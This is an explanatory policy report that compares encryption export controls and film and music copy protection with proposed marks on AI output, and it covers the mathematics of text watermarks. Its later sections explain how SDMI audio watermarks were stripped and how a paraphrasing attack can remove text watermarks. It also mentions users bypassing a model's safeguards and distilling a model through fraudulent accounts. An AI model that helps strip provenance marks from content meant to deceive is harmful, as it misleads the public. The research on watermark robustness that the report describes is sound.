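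In September 1999 the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the three judges' opinion. After the new rules appeared in January 2000, it sent the case back to those judges. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Commerce Department then told Bernstein he could post his code.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he needed licences for the programs but not for a textbook chapter containing encryption code. A district court ruled against him in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said that courts should consider what the code does, and that national security might justify a restriction. It returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

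A federal court in Washington had rejected Karn's First Amendment claim. It also refused to consider his argument that the same ciphers were already available abroad, treating that as a foreign policy question for the president. Neither Bernstein nor Junger ended with a final appeals court judgment striking down the controls, though campaigners often cite them as the cases that freed encryption.

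The rulings' value as precedents for open-weight models is also uncertain. The judges were considering instructions that programmers write and read. Model weights are billions of numbers produced by training, which nobody can read in the same way, so a court might see them as purely functional. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them. A ban on publishing weights would raise the question of whether they count as speech, whereas a duty to label AI output raises the separate problem of compelled speech.

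### What the controls may have delayed

The best argument for the controls is that they delayed strong encryption in the software most people used. A determined user could find PGP or buy a German product, but most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or email program, and American companies made most of those programs.

Some evidence for this comes from a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues quote. It found that American software still dominated world markets and that export controls might have discouraged American producers from improving the security features of general-purpose software. That would have hurt the software industry but helped the NSA read foreign communications.

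The two agencies that wrote the study also helped run the controls, so they had reason to believe the policy worked. But companies that opposed the controls described the same effect. They told Congress that making separate products for American and foreign customers was impractical. A company that shipped one version worldwide had to make it weak enough to export, so its American customers also got the weaker version. In 1998 the government's advisory committee reported that business customers often refused to buy software without strong encryption, which suggests that by then American firms were losing sales because of the delay.

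In 1996, a National Research Council committee thought that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and, on balance, desirable, but it recommended relaxing the controls gradually instead of abolishing them. On that view, delaying the spread of encryption by a few years could have been worthwhile even though the controls were bound to fail eventually.

No public evidence shows what the delay achieved. Measuring it would require knowing how much foreign traffic the NSA could read only because keys were weak. The delay also affected shoppers and banks, who used the same 40-bit products as the NSA's targets. A student with access to a university computer room could break the encryption in those products. The record therefore supports a limited claim for the defenders, that controlling a few dominant suppliers can change what ordinary users have, even while experts obtain the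 forbidden product with little trouble.

### Weak keys that outlived the rules

The controls also left behind a security problem. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on which ciphers to use and then exchange a temporary key. In the 1990s American companies added weak "export-grade" options to this process so that exported browsers could connect to secure sites. These options limited the keys used in the exchange to 512 bits. These keys are longer than DES keys because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number or solving a related problem, without trying every key.

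By 1999 researchers had shown that 512-bit keys were too short to be secure. *Security of E-commerce threatened by 512-bit number factorization*, from CWI, the Dutch national mathematics institute, describes how about 300 workstations and PCs factored a 512-bit number. Experts 25 years earlier had expected the calculation to take more than 50 billion years of computing time. CWI warned that the international version of SSL, the system then protecting web connections, used 512-bit keys.

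The export rules changed a few months later, but the old options stayed in widely used software. In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited these options, FREAK and Logjam. In both attacks, an attacker positioned between a browser and a website alters their opening messages so that the connection uses an export-grade key, even though the browser and website support much stronger encryption. The attacker then breaks the weak key and can read or change the traffic. FREAK worked against RSA, the system CWI had discussed, and Logjam worked against Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys.

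Internet scans found that many web servers still accepted export-grade keys 15 years after American companies had stopped needing them. People could be at risk without choosing weak encryption, because administrators had left an old option switched on. The FREAK attack also relied on faults that made browsers accept a weak key they had not requested. Software makers and website operators then had to remove the old options.

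An AI mark does not weaken encryption, so a provenance mandate would not create this particular danger. But the episode shows that a feature added to satisfy a regulator can remain long after the rule has ended. If providers embed account identifiers in their marks to comply with a tracing requirement, repealing it will not remove the identifiers from files already in circulation, and some providers may never change their software.

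### Export controls on AI models

The United States recently faced the same choice between controlling a supplier and controlling published files. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule excluded models whose developers had published their weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published one, since a foreign government would have little reason to steal those.

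The department judged that the benefits of publishing open weights outweighed the risks at the time. It also followed the old principle that export law exempts published information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the exemption exists because controlling such information would be futile and would restrict research and public debate. Like the encryption rules of 2000, the 2025 rule would have kept controls on companies that held secret technology, but not on material anyone could download. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

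Export controls are difficult to enforce even on files that remain secret. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that exporters almost always transfer AI models electronically, so customs officers have nothing to inspect and authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that American agencies have mostly avoided controls on AI software because many such controls would not work.

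Controlling a hosted service is much easier. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concern that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government lifted the restrictions within three weeks, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

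Officials in the 1990s could not have switched off PGP like this. Anthropic had never given its customers the weights, so they had nothing to run when it stopped the service. But the order also cut off American users, whom the government had not meant to restrict. Customers who lost access could turn to other suppliers. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model advertised as available across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on one from Alibaba.

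Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the American order. The order may have influenced their timing and advertising, but leading models take a long time to train, so the developers must have started work well before it. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, and price may explain much of the change. Like the encryption surveys for an earlier product, the figures show that foreign substitutes exist and that many developers use them, but they do not show that the June order led customers to switch.

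The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) accepts much of this evidence but wants governments to check who owns and controls the customers, and to cooperate with allies, rather than drop the controls. It notes that Chinese companies on a Pentagon list could legally buy American AI services through subsidiaries in Singapore. Companies can also train a rival model on a hosted model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic accused Alibaba of doing this with about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude.

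### Where open weights resemble encryption

Published weights resemble PGP in the ways that defeated the export rules. Anyone can copy them, the copies work without the developer's help, and developers in several countries offer alternatives. If one government forbids a model, users elsewhere can keep sharing it. Models altered to leave their output unmarked spread easily for the same reasons.

A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description of the cipher, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money. Governments may therefore be able to influence which models get built, or whether a developer publishes the weights, in a way they never could with encryption software.

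The influence of export controls is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of American chip restrictions failed to open a lasting gap with China, and may have encouraged Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. Cremean sees limited benefits from the controls. But Chinese developers might have advanced faster with unrestricted access to chips, so a small gap does not prove that the controls had no effect.

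The scarcity of training resources helps provenance less than it might seem. Faking a photograph requires an image model good enough to fool viewers, and many people already have such models on their computers. Controls on future frontier models would not affect those copies.

### A duty to mark denies nobody the product

The encryption rules gave foreign customers a worse product. A German bank limited to 40-bit keys had a strong reason to buy from Brokat, even if it had nothing to hide from the police. A marked picture looks the same to its user as an unmarked one, so most people have no comparable reason to change suppliers. A provenance mandate should therefore drive away fewer customers than the export controls did.

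Clipper is a closer parallel in this respect, since it offered people strong encryption along with a feature that let the government listen to their calls. They avoided it because of that feature. A mark that shows only that a machine made a picture reveals much less about the user, but one that identifies the user's account would give far more people a reason to avoid it. Governments that want wide compliance have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to keep marks anonymous.

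Export controls and provenance mandates also reach different companies. American export controls could not bind Brokat, which built its products in Germany. A provenance mandate applies to what companies offer inside a market, so the EU can require marks from an American or Chinese service that wants European customers. Foreign supply weakens such a mandate only if the supplier has no EU business to lose or the user needs no supplier, as with a model already downloaded.

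## The record of copy protection for music and film

Record companies and film studios, like the officials who tried to control encryption, struggled because copying a digital file costs almost nothing. They encrypted films and songs so that only approved devices could play them, added marks with instructions that devices were supposed to follow, and hid a different code in each copy to trace leaks. People who cite copy protection as a failure usually mean the encryption. The marks and the tracing codes have had different results.

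### DVD encryption and DeCSS

Studios hesitated to sell films in digital form because a digital copy is as good as the original. In mid-1996 the electronics and computer industries developed for them the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts films on DVD. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described the arrangement in *Universal v Corley* (2001). A player needs the CSS algorithm and a set of secret "player keys". The studios licensed both to manufacturers, who promised to keep the keys confidential and to prevent their drives from passing the film's data to a recording device. A licensed player shows the film but does not let the viewer save an unencrypted copy.

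Encryption normally protects a message from a third person who does not have the key. A DVD buyer, however, has both the encrypted film and the key, which is stored in the player so that it can decrypt the film. The manufacturer can only try to hide the key. CSS keys were only 40 bits long, as weak as those in exported browsers, but a longer key would not have stopped someone who could read it from the player.

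In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online did this with a licensed software player for Windows. The court record suggests that Johansen wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system with no licensed player. He wrote a program called DeCSS that decrypts a DVD and saves the film to the hard disk with almost no loss of quality. Within months, hundreds of websites were offering it. The studios sent warning letters, but some sites refused to remove the program.

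Eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, for posting DeCSS with an article about it. A court ordered him not to post the program or knowingly link to it. The appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech, as judges had in the encryption cases, but upheld the order because it targeted what the program did. The order bound Corley and his company but could not remove the copies that other people already had.

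### Why one successful copier can supply everyone

Four Microsoft researchers gave the best-known explanation of this problem in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002). They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copied files, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some buyers of any widely sold work will get it in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link people.

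Suppose a million people buy a film and one in 100,000 of them will break its protection and upload it. On average, ten people will do so. If buyers act independently, the chance that nobody uploads the film is about one in 22,000. Protection that stopped nine out of ten of those people would still fail 63% of the time. Once one person uploads the film, everyone else can download it without any technical skill. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" in *DarkNet* (2002), a post on his blog Freedom to Tinker. Tools for breaking the protection spread the same way.

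The argument depends on how easily people can find and exchange files. Biddle and colleagues accepted that even weak protection would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups. Lawsuits had already shut down large servers of music files and effectively closed Napster, a file-sharing service that relied on a central index. The researchers had no measurements of how much encryption reduced copying. CSS had failed to keep films off the internet, but DVDs were still profitable for the studios, and the researchers noted that the format had succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry". At the time, downloading a film took so much patience that most people preferred to rent one for a few dollars.

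Biddle and colleagues also concluded that a shop competing with free copies would probably earn more by selling unprotected files. A free copy of a song plays on any device, which makes it more useful than a protected file that plays only on approved devices.

### Sales after record labels dropped copy protection

EMI began selling unprotected downloads in 2007, and the other major labels had followed by early 2009. In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018), the economist Laurina Zhang used these different dates to estimate how removing copy protection affected sales. She found that it increased digital music sales by about 10%. Sales of less popular albums rose by about 30%, while top-selling albums gained nothing. One plausible reason is that sharing introduces listeners to music they would not otherwise have heard, whereas they already know the hits.

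Because the labels switched at different times, Zhang could separate the effect of the change from the general growth of downloading. Her results support the prediction about sales, but they do not measure how much people copied. Ordinary CDs had no encryption, so anyone who wanted an unprotected copy of a popular song could already make one or find one online. Removing the protection from paid downloads therefore gave copiers little they did not already have. A studio that released a film only in encrypted form could not assume it would do as well by dropping the encryption.

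*Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management* (Vernik, Purohit and Desai, 2011) used a mathematical model to show that removing restrictions can reduce piracy, because some people who copy music to avoid the restrictions would buy an unrestricted version. Zhang's sales figures do not show whether this happened in practice.

### The SDMI challenge

The music industry also tried to make portable players recognise and reject copied songs. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music and technology companies, wanted its members' devices to check for a watermark before accepting a file. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues in Felten's group, gives the most detailed account of how the candidate watermarks worked. A device would accept a watermarked song only if it had never been compressed, because people usually compressed songs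 before sharing them online. The researchers inferred that this required two marks: a robust one that would survive compression and identify the song as protected, and a fragile one that compression would destroy. A file with only the robust mark had probably come from the internet.

In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to attack four watermarks and two other technologies over about three weeks. For each watermark, it supplied one song in marked and unmarked versions and a second song in a marked version only. Contestants had to remove the mark from the second song without noticeably harming the sound. They could use an online checker to find out whether an attempt had succeeded, but SDMI gave them no description of the watermarks and no detection software.

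The group began by comparing the marked and unmarked versions of the first song.

| Watermark | What the comparison revealed | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pairs of faint echoes that changed every fiftieth of a second | Measure how the marking had altered the first song, then reverse that alteration in the second |
| B | Narrow gaps in the sound near 2,800 and 3,500 hertz | Fill the gaps with random values |
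| C | Short bursts of sound near 1,350 hertz | Shift the pitch by about a quarter tone, or filter out that frequency |
| F | Not reported | Speed up and slow down the song very slightly, moving sounds by at most 0.6 milliseconds |

Watermark A's echoes followed a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 steps. Once the researchers knew this, they searched for patents and found a matching description in one belonging to Aris, which had become part of the watermarking firm Verance. They had not needed to understand the mark to remove it, because their first attack had undone the measured difference.

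SDMI's checker confirmed successful attacks on all four watermarks. Whether the results sounded good enough remained in dispute, although the group's attacks on watermark C passed SDMI's tests with expert listeners. Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings* reported that only one other group claimed successful attacks. The contest was in some ways harder than a real attack, since contestants had little time and no detector to take apart. But they could compare marked and unmarked versions of a song, and someone attacking a product in use might not find an unmarked one.

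One of the other two technologies was meant to stop people from assembling their own CDs. It added a short, quiet track that players would check against the disc's list of song lengths. The group found only 16 bits of information in the track, which allows 65,536 versions, and at nine kilobytes each, all of them would fit on a single CD. The group could not confirm its analysis because the online checker for this technology never worked. SDMI suspended its work in May 2001 without agreeing on a technology for screening files.

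### Laws for recorders and television sets

A watermark blocks nothing unless a device checks for it. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that a player that can't play some files is less useful than one that plays everything, so manufacturers would be unlikely to add detectors unless the law required it. The United States tried such legal requirements with different kinds of recorder.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 requires consumer digital audio recorders to include the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. The system uses codes that show whether music is under copyright and whether the recording is an original or a copy. An owner can make any number of copies from a purchased disc, but the recorder will not make digital copies of those copies. The statute, published in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 10*, also bans the sale of devices mainly intended to bypass the system.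 Recorders must read the copyright code, but record companies do not have to add it to their discs.

The Act covers only machines whose digital recording function is mainly for copying music, which leaves out computers. In 1998, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued Diamond, the maker of a portable MP3 player called the Rio. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) ruled for the appeals court that the Rio was not covered either, since it copied music from a computer's hard disk. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, and the rules required recorders to treat uncoded music as an original. A lower court had warned that anyone could escape the Act by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain replied that this might be true, but that Congress seemed to have created the loophole deliberately. The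 Act remained in force for digital tape and disc recorders while listeners moved their music to computers.

Congress wrote a more specific rule for video recorders in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Studios were already putting electrical pulses on video cassettes to spoil copies. The pulses upset a recorder's automatic gain control, the circuit that adjusts the strength of the incoming signal. From April 2000, anyone selling new VHS recorders had to ensure that the machines either did not record such a signal or produced a badly distorted picture. Makers of Beta recorders, by then rare, did not have to comply until annual US sales reached 1,000. The rule also exempted professional equipment and recorders that people already owned. In return, Congress forbade studios and broadcasters to use the pulses to stop viewers from recording ordinary free television.

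This rule was far easier to follow than a general duty to detect copied films because it applied to a physical product and a known technique. Because DVDs soon replaced cassettes, the rule does not establish how much copying such a mandate can prevent. Congress also stated in the DMCA that the Act did not otherwise require makers of electronics and computers to design their products to respond to copy protection.

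In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to impose a similar duty on digital television with a rule on the "broadcast flag", a short code sent with a programme to tell receivers not to redistribute it. Stations broadcast programmes unencrypted, so a receiver that ignored the flag could still show and save them. The FCC therefore required every receiver made from 1 July 2005 to recognise and obey the flag. EFF objects in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* that this would have ended the manufacture of open hardware. Libraries also complained that the flag would probably have stopped staff at North Carolina State University who were helping a Spanish teacher put short television clips online for students.

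A federal appeals court struck down the rule two months before it was due to take effect. Edwards (2005), in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al*, explained that Congress had given the FCC authority over televisions only while they receive a broadcast, and the flag affected them afterwards. The court did not consider whether the flag would have worked or whether it conflicted with copyright law. The case therefore shows that a regulator may lack the legal power to impose a device mandate, but it is not evidence that such mandates fail in practice.

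### Blu-ray players that check the soundtrack

The studios later achieved by contract something like what the FCC had attempted by regulation. To make players that read encrypted Blu-ray discs, a manufacturer needs secret keys from AACS LA, a licensing body whose founders include Disney, Warner Bros., Sony, Intel and Microsoft. The licence, the *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), provides for testing products and for invalidating keys so that they can no longer decrypt films. A manufacturer that ignored the terms would risk its whole product.

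One of these terms concerns Cinavia, a watermark from Verance that is hidden in film soundtracks. Philips' *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* (2017) states that all Blu-ray players have had to support it since February 2012. Samsung tells its customers that cinema soundtracks contain a version of the mark that permits playback only on professional equipment. If someone films a screening with a camcorder and burns the recording to a disc, a Blu-ray player detects the mark and stops. Soundtracks on commercial discs can contain a different version. If a player finds that version but no AACS encryption, it treats the disc as an unauthorised copy and mutes the sound.

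The mark is very robust. *Cinavia DRM*, an article on the technology news site AnandTech, describes a test with a pirated film whose noisy soundtrack had probably been recorded with a microphone. A PlayStation 3 still detected the mark and stopped the film within a few seconds. The mark had apparently survived the cinema's loudspeakers, the noise of the room and the making of the video file. The EU Code similarly expects AI marks to survive the "analogue hole".

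However, people can avoid Cinavia without altering the watermark by using a player that has no detector. AnandTech notes that only the AACS licence requires the detector, so manufacturers that do not need the licence can omit the detector. Users with backup copies of their discs turned to media players without one, such as the Boxee Box and WDTV Live. Philips tells customers that unauthorised copies will not play, but this is true only of equipment with the detector.

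AnandTech gives the example of a person who unknowingly buys a pirated disc. When the player mutes the sound, the buyer learns that the disc is a copy. The buyer had no reason to look for an unlicensed player beforehand and may be glad to know. In this situation Cinavia works like a label, although it was meant to restrict people.

### Codes that trace leaked films

Studios use other watermarks to trace leaks. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks*, a paper on adding Cinavia to films, contrasts watermarks that stop playback with forensic watermarks, which allow tracking only after a theft. Players don't need to detect a forensic watermark, and the film plays normally for everyone.

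In 1982 the film manufacturer Kodak and the studios' trade association developed a pattern of very small dots for tracing pirated films. A laboratory added a different arrangement of dots to several frames of each cinema print. If a pirated version appeared, investigators could read the dots and identify which cinemas had shown that print. Another company, Deluxe, later used larger, reddish-brown dots that a camcorder was more likely to capture. They were visible enough that irritated filmgoers called them "crap code".

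Digital projectors can add a new code at every showing. The studios' specification for digital cinema requires a 35-bit mark in every five minutes of film. Sixteen bits record the time to the nearest quarter-hour, which is enough to cover a full year, and the other 19 can distinguish about 524,000 projectors or locations. A recording made in a cinema can therefore be traced to a place and time, but not to the person who filmed it.

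Hidden marks on awards screeners can be used to trace a leaked copy to a named person. Studios send these advance copies to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, who vote for the Oscars. In 2004, investigators used the marks to trace screeners that had appeared online to the actor Carmine Caridi, who had passed his copies to a man in Illinois. The Academy expelled Caridi, and a court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000. The case shows that a mark can identify the source of a leak when the studio has a list of the recipients and there are only a few thousand of them. It does not show how many other members the marks deterred, and expelling Caridi did not remove the films from the internet.

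Biddle and colleagues expected marks that identify each buyer's copy to have fewer technical problems than marks that playback devices must detect and act on. Only the publisher needs the detector and secret key for a buyer's mark, so a leaker cannot check whether an attempt to remove it has worked, whereas anyone can test an altered file for a mark like Cinavia on an ordinary player. But buyers with differently marked copies can compare or average their files to damage the marks. Preparing a different copy for every buyer also costs more than selling identical ones.

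### What the ban on circumvention tools did

Besides encryption and marks, the industry relied on the DMCA, which made it illegal to defeat them. The statute, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, forbids breaking a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. It also bans trade in tools designed mainly to defeat access or copy controls. It does not separately forbid a person with lawful access to a work to bypass a measure that only prevents copying, although the copying itself may infringe copyright. Courts can award $200 to $2,500 for each act or tool. Criminal penalties, up to five years in prison for a first offence, apply only to wilful violations for commercial or financial gain.

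The ban worked against companies that sold copying software openly. In 2004 a federal court ordered 321 Studios, an American company, to stop selling its DVD-copying programs, and the company closed that August. In 2008 RealNetworks, a much larger software company, launched a program that saved DVDs to a computer in a form the user could not share freely. A court blocked the program's sale, and RealNetworks settled in 2010. Both companies had offices, bank accounts and products in shops, so the studios knew whom to sue.

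Private users were much harder to control. Someone who copied a DVD at home with a free program left no sales record, and studios had little reason to search for individuals who did not share the result. Programmers in France distributed a free software library for decrypting DVDs, and courts outside the United States did not always agree that such tools were unlawful. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003. The American ban kept DVD copiers out of shops and mainstream software, which may have discouraged people unwilling to look for a free alternative, but it did not make the tools scarce.

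Researchers who wanted to publish under their own names had more to lose than anonymous users. Felten's group had turned down SDMI's prize money, which came with a confidentiality agreement, and planned to present its paper at a workshop in April 2001. On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, an RIAA executive and secretary of the SDMI Foundation, wrote to Felten, copying Princeton and the workshop's organisers. The contest's terms had waived legal claims only for the contest. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, warned that releasing the findings "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the DMCA. He asked the group to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. He added that Verance's watermark was already in commercial use, so disclosure could damage more than a trial product.

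Felten announced on 26 April that the group would not present the paper. The researchers then asked a court to declare that they had a right to publish it. In June, lawyers for the RIAA and SDMI told the judge that both organisations had repeatedly said they did not intend to sue (RIAA and SDMI, 2001). Felten's co-author Scott Craver presented the paper in August, but Felten called this only a partial victory, according to IT World Canada. The judge dismissed the case in November. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the government had assured the court that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying access controls. EFF represented the researchers, but Oppenheim's letter shows that they had reason to worry. The threat delayed the paper by about four months, and the dismissal left other researchers without a binding ruling to rely on.

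The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* cites another programmer who was prosecuted, Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian charged under the ban on trading in circumvention tools. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted the company in 2002.

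The DMCA has exceptions for research, but they fit watermarks poorly. The encryption research exception requires a good-faith effort to get permission first, and it defines encryption as scrambling information, which a watermark does not do. The security testing exception covers accessing computers and networks with the owner's permission. Any law against removing AI marks would need a clearer exception for people who test them.

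### What carries over to AI marks

The Blu-ray licence suggests that companies might apply or read AI marks if compliance were a condition of getting something they need. A camera maker that wants browsers to trust its signed metadata needs a certificate they recognise, and the issuer can set conditions. Such conditions do not constrain someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model and needs nothing more from anyone, just as the makers of the Boxee Box did not need an AACS licence to play marked copies.

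Laws against removing marks would probably work as unevenly as the DMCA has. They could keep removal software out of major app stores and stop established companies from advertising it. They would do much less to stop a free program shared between private users or published in another country. The EU Code's clause on removal tools applies to even fewer people because it binds only signatories.

The DMCA is a poor substitute for a law about AI marks. One provision forbids people to remove "copyright management information", such as an author's name or an identifying number, but only if they know or have reason to know that this will help someone infringe a copyright. A person who removes the mark from a fake photograph to deceive voters may not infringe any copyright. Much AI output has no copyright in the United States, because American law requires a human author. The DMCA also lets people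 bypass an access control that secretly collects personal information about what they do online, if all they do is stop the collection. A law against removing AI marks could include a similar exception for marks that secretly identify the user.

The darknet argument needs the most adjustment to apply to AI provenance. One unprotected copy may be enough to defeat a studio's effort to keep a film off file-sharing networks, but a labelling rule can tolerate some failures. If a million people each generate a picture and ten of them remove the mark, readers can still identify the other 999,990. Even a removal tool that everyone can download does not affect the marks of people who never use it.

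But the argument still applies to any particular fake. If the person who makes a picture of a flooded hospital removes its watermark before posting it, every later copy will lack it too. The ten unmarked pictures could include the ones meant to deceive the most people.

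## Mathematical results on whether a mark can be permanent

Computer scientists have proved several theorems about whether a watermark can be made impossible to remove, so that nobody could strip it from a fake before posting it. Most of these theorems are about text, where checking for a watermark is a statistical test.

### Counting favoured words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally decides which token is picked. Watermarking replaces it with a number calculated from a secret key and the few words before. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can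 repeat the calculation and count how often the text's word choices match it.

The easiest scheme to analyse comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each word, the software uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, and then slightly raises the scores of the green words. Where several words would do, the model now tends to choose a green one. Where only one word fits, it usually wins even if it is red. The detector does not need the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green words and computes

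z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where g is the number of green words, T is the length of the text and γ is the share of green words expected by chance. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

Suppose half of all words are green (γ = 0.5) and 62% of the words in a text are green. In 200 words, that is 124 green words against an expected 100. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 3.4. In 1,000 words, it is 620 against an expected 500. The standard deviation is about 15.8, so z is about 7.6. The longer text gives much stronger evidence because chance variation grows only with the square root of the length.

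Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate the test with a threshold of z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. At that threshold, the detector would miss the 200-word passage, which would need to be about 280 words long with the same share of green words. Lowering the threshold to 3.4 would catch the shorter passage, but a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would then wrongly flag about 34 of them instead of three. These rates hold only if each word is like a fresh coin toss. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name scores too high, so the detector should count each such pair only once.

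### SynthID-Text and Claude's version

Green lists change how often the model uses particular words, which can make the writing slightly worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which avoids this with a knockout tournament. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidate words using the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. The key and the previous four tokens determine three scores of 0 or 1 for each word. The software pairs the candidates and keeps the word with the higher first score in each pair, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with the second and third scores, and the model writes the last remaining word.

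Each word comes up as often as it would without the tournament, averaged over all the scores the key might have produced. But in any one text, the chosen words tend to have high scores. The detector averages the scores over every word and round and checks whether the result is above one half. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the formula z = (average − ½) / √(1/(4mn)) for m rounds and n tokens. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. With that many rounds, an average of 0.526 over 200 tokens is enough for z = 4, whereas a green-list text of that length would need 64% green words.

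Adding rounds helps only up to a point, because each round leaves less choice for the next. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that in all existing layered watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities, each layer has lower expected detectability than the one before. DeepMind proposed an alternative detector trained on examples, but *TextSeal* (2026) avoids it because the detector's results depend on its training texts, and a false positive could lead to a wrongful accusation.

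Anthropic uses "a version of" SynthID-Text for Claude but has not disclosed its settings, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a passage must be for reliable detection. The company says the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user.

All these schemes need entropy, meaning uncertainty about which word comes next. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the key can't affect the choice. The same is true in computer code wherever a different term would break the program. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in someone's essay, nearly all the words are the writer's, and only the few corrections can carry the watermark. A translation by Claude carries more signal, because Claude chooses every word.

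Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested about 500 passages of roughly 200 tokens, using a stronger bias than in the example above, and detected 98.4% of them. The failures were mostly low-entropy texts. In one, the model had reproduced a sports interview almost word for word, and z was −1.13. Detection may get harder as models improve, since Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to produce lower-entropy text. According to Anthropic's help page on marking, six older Claude models may also fail to mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

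### Why a patient attacker can remove any strong watermark

The best-known negative result comes from *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), which proves that, under two assumptions, no "strong" watermark is possible for text or images, even if the key and the detector stay secret. The paper calls a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot remove it without seriously reducing the quality of the content.

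The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether an altered answer is at least as good as the original, for instance by asking a chatbot to grade both. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality, and that a series of these changes can turn any good answer into any other good answer. For text, a small open model can make the changes by filling in blanked-out phrases.

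An attacker with a watermarked essay can repeatedly replace a random phrase, keeping each change only if the new version is as good as the old one. After enough accepted changes, the essay is practically a random draw from all the good essays that can be reached this way. It no longer depends on the original essay, and none of the changes depended on the key. The detector will therefore flag it only as often as it flags text unrelated to the key, which is its false positive rate. A detector with a low false positive rate will rarely catch this attacker.

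In the basic version of the theorem, the attack's probability of success is about half of one minus the detector's false positive rate, or 45% if that rate is 10%. The probability is halved because the proof assumes only that the changes connect answers of at least median quality. If they also connect nearly all the weaker answers, the success rate approaches 90%. The number of attempts depends on how many steps it takes to remove all trace of the original essay and how often a change preserves quality.

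The second assumption is easier to dispute. A set of equations may have only one correct solution, which leaves no series of good answers to move through. Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark is impossible there too, since it also requires many acceptable answers to choose from. That answers the objection for equations, but it doesn't show that small changes connect all the good answers to an open-ended question, or connect them quickly. The researchers' trials give the assumption some support, since the attack removed marks from all five text and image schemes they tried with only minor loss of quality.

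They also expect better models to favour the attacker. In a thought experiment, a user asks for an essay that meets an arbitrary numerical condition that only one good essay satisfies. A model able to comply would have no choices left in which to hide a mark. Models in 2023 could not follow such an instruction.

The theorem does not rule out watermarks that resist a defined set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. In the simplest green-list scheme, where the model uses only green words, someone who changes 200 words in a 1,000-word text can turn at most 400 words red, because each change also alters the list for the next word. The remaining 600 green words still give a z-score of 6.3. Zhang and colleagues accept that such "weak" watermarks can keep AI text out of training data and make cheating less convenient.

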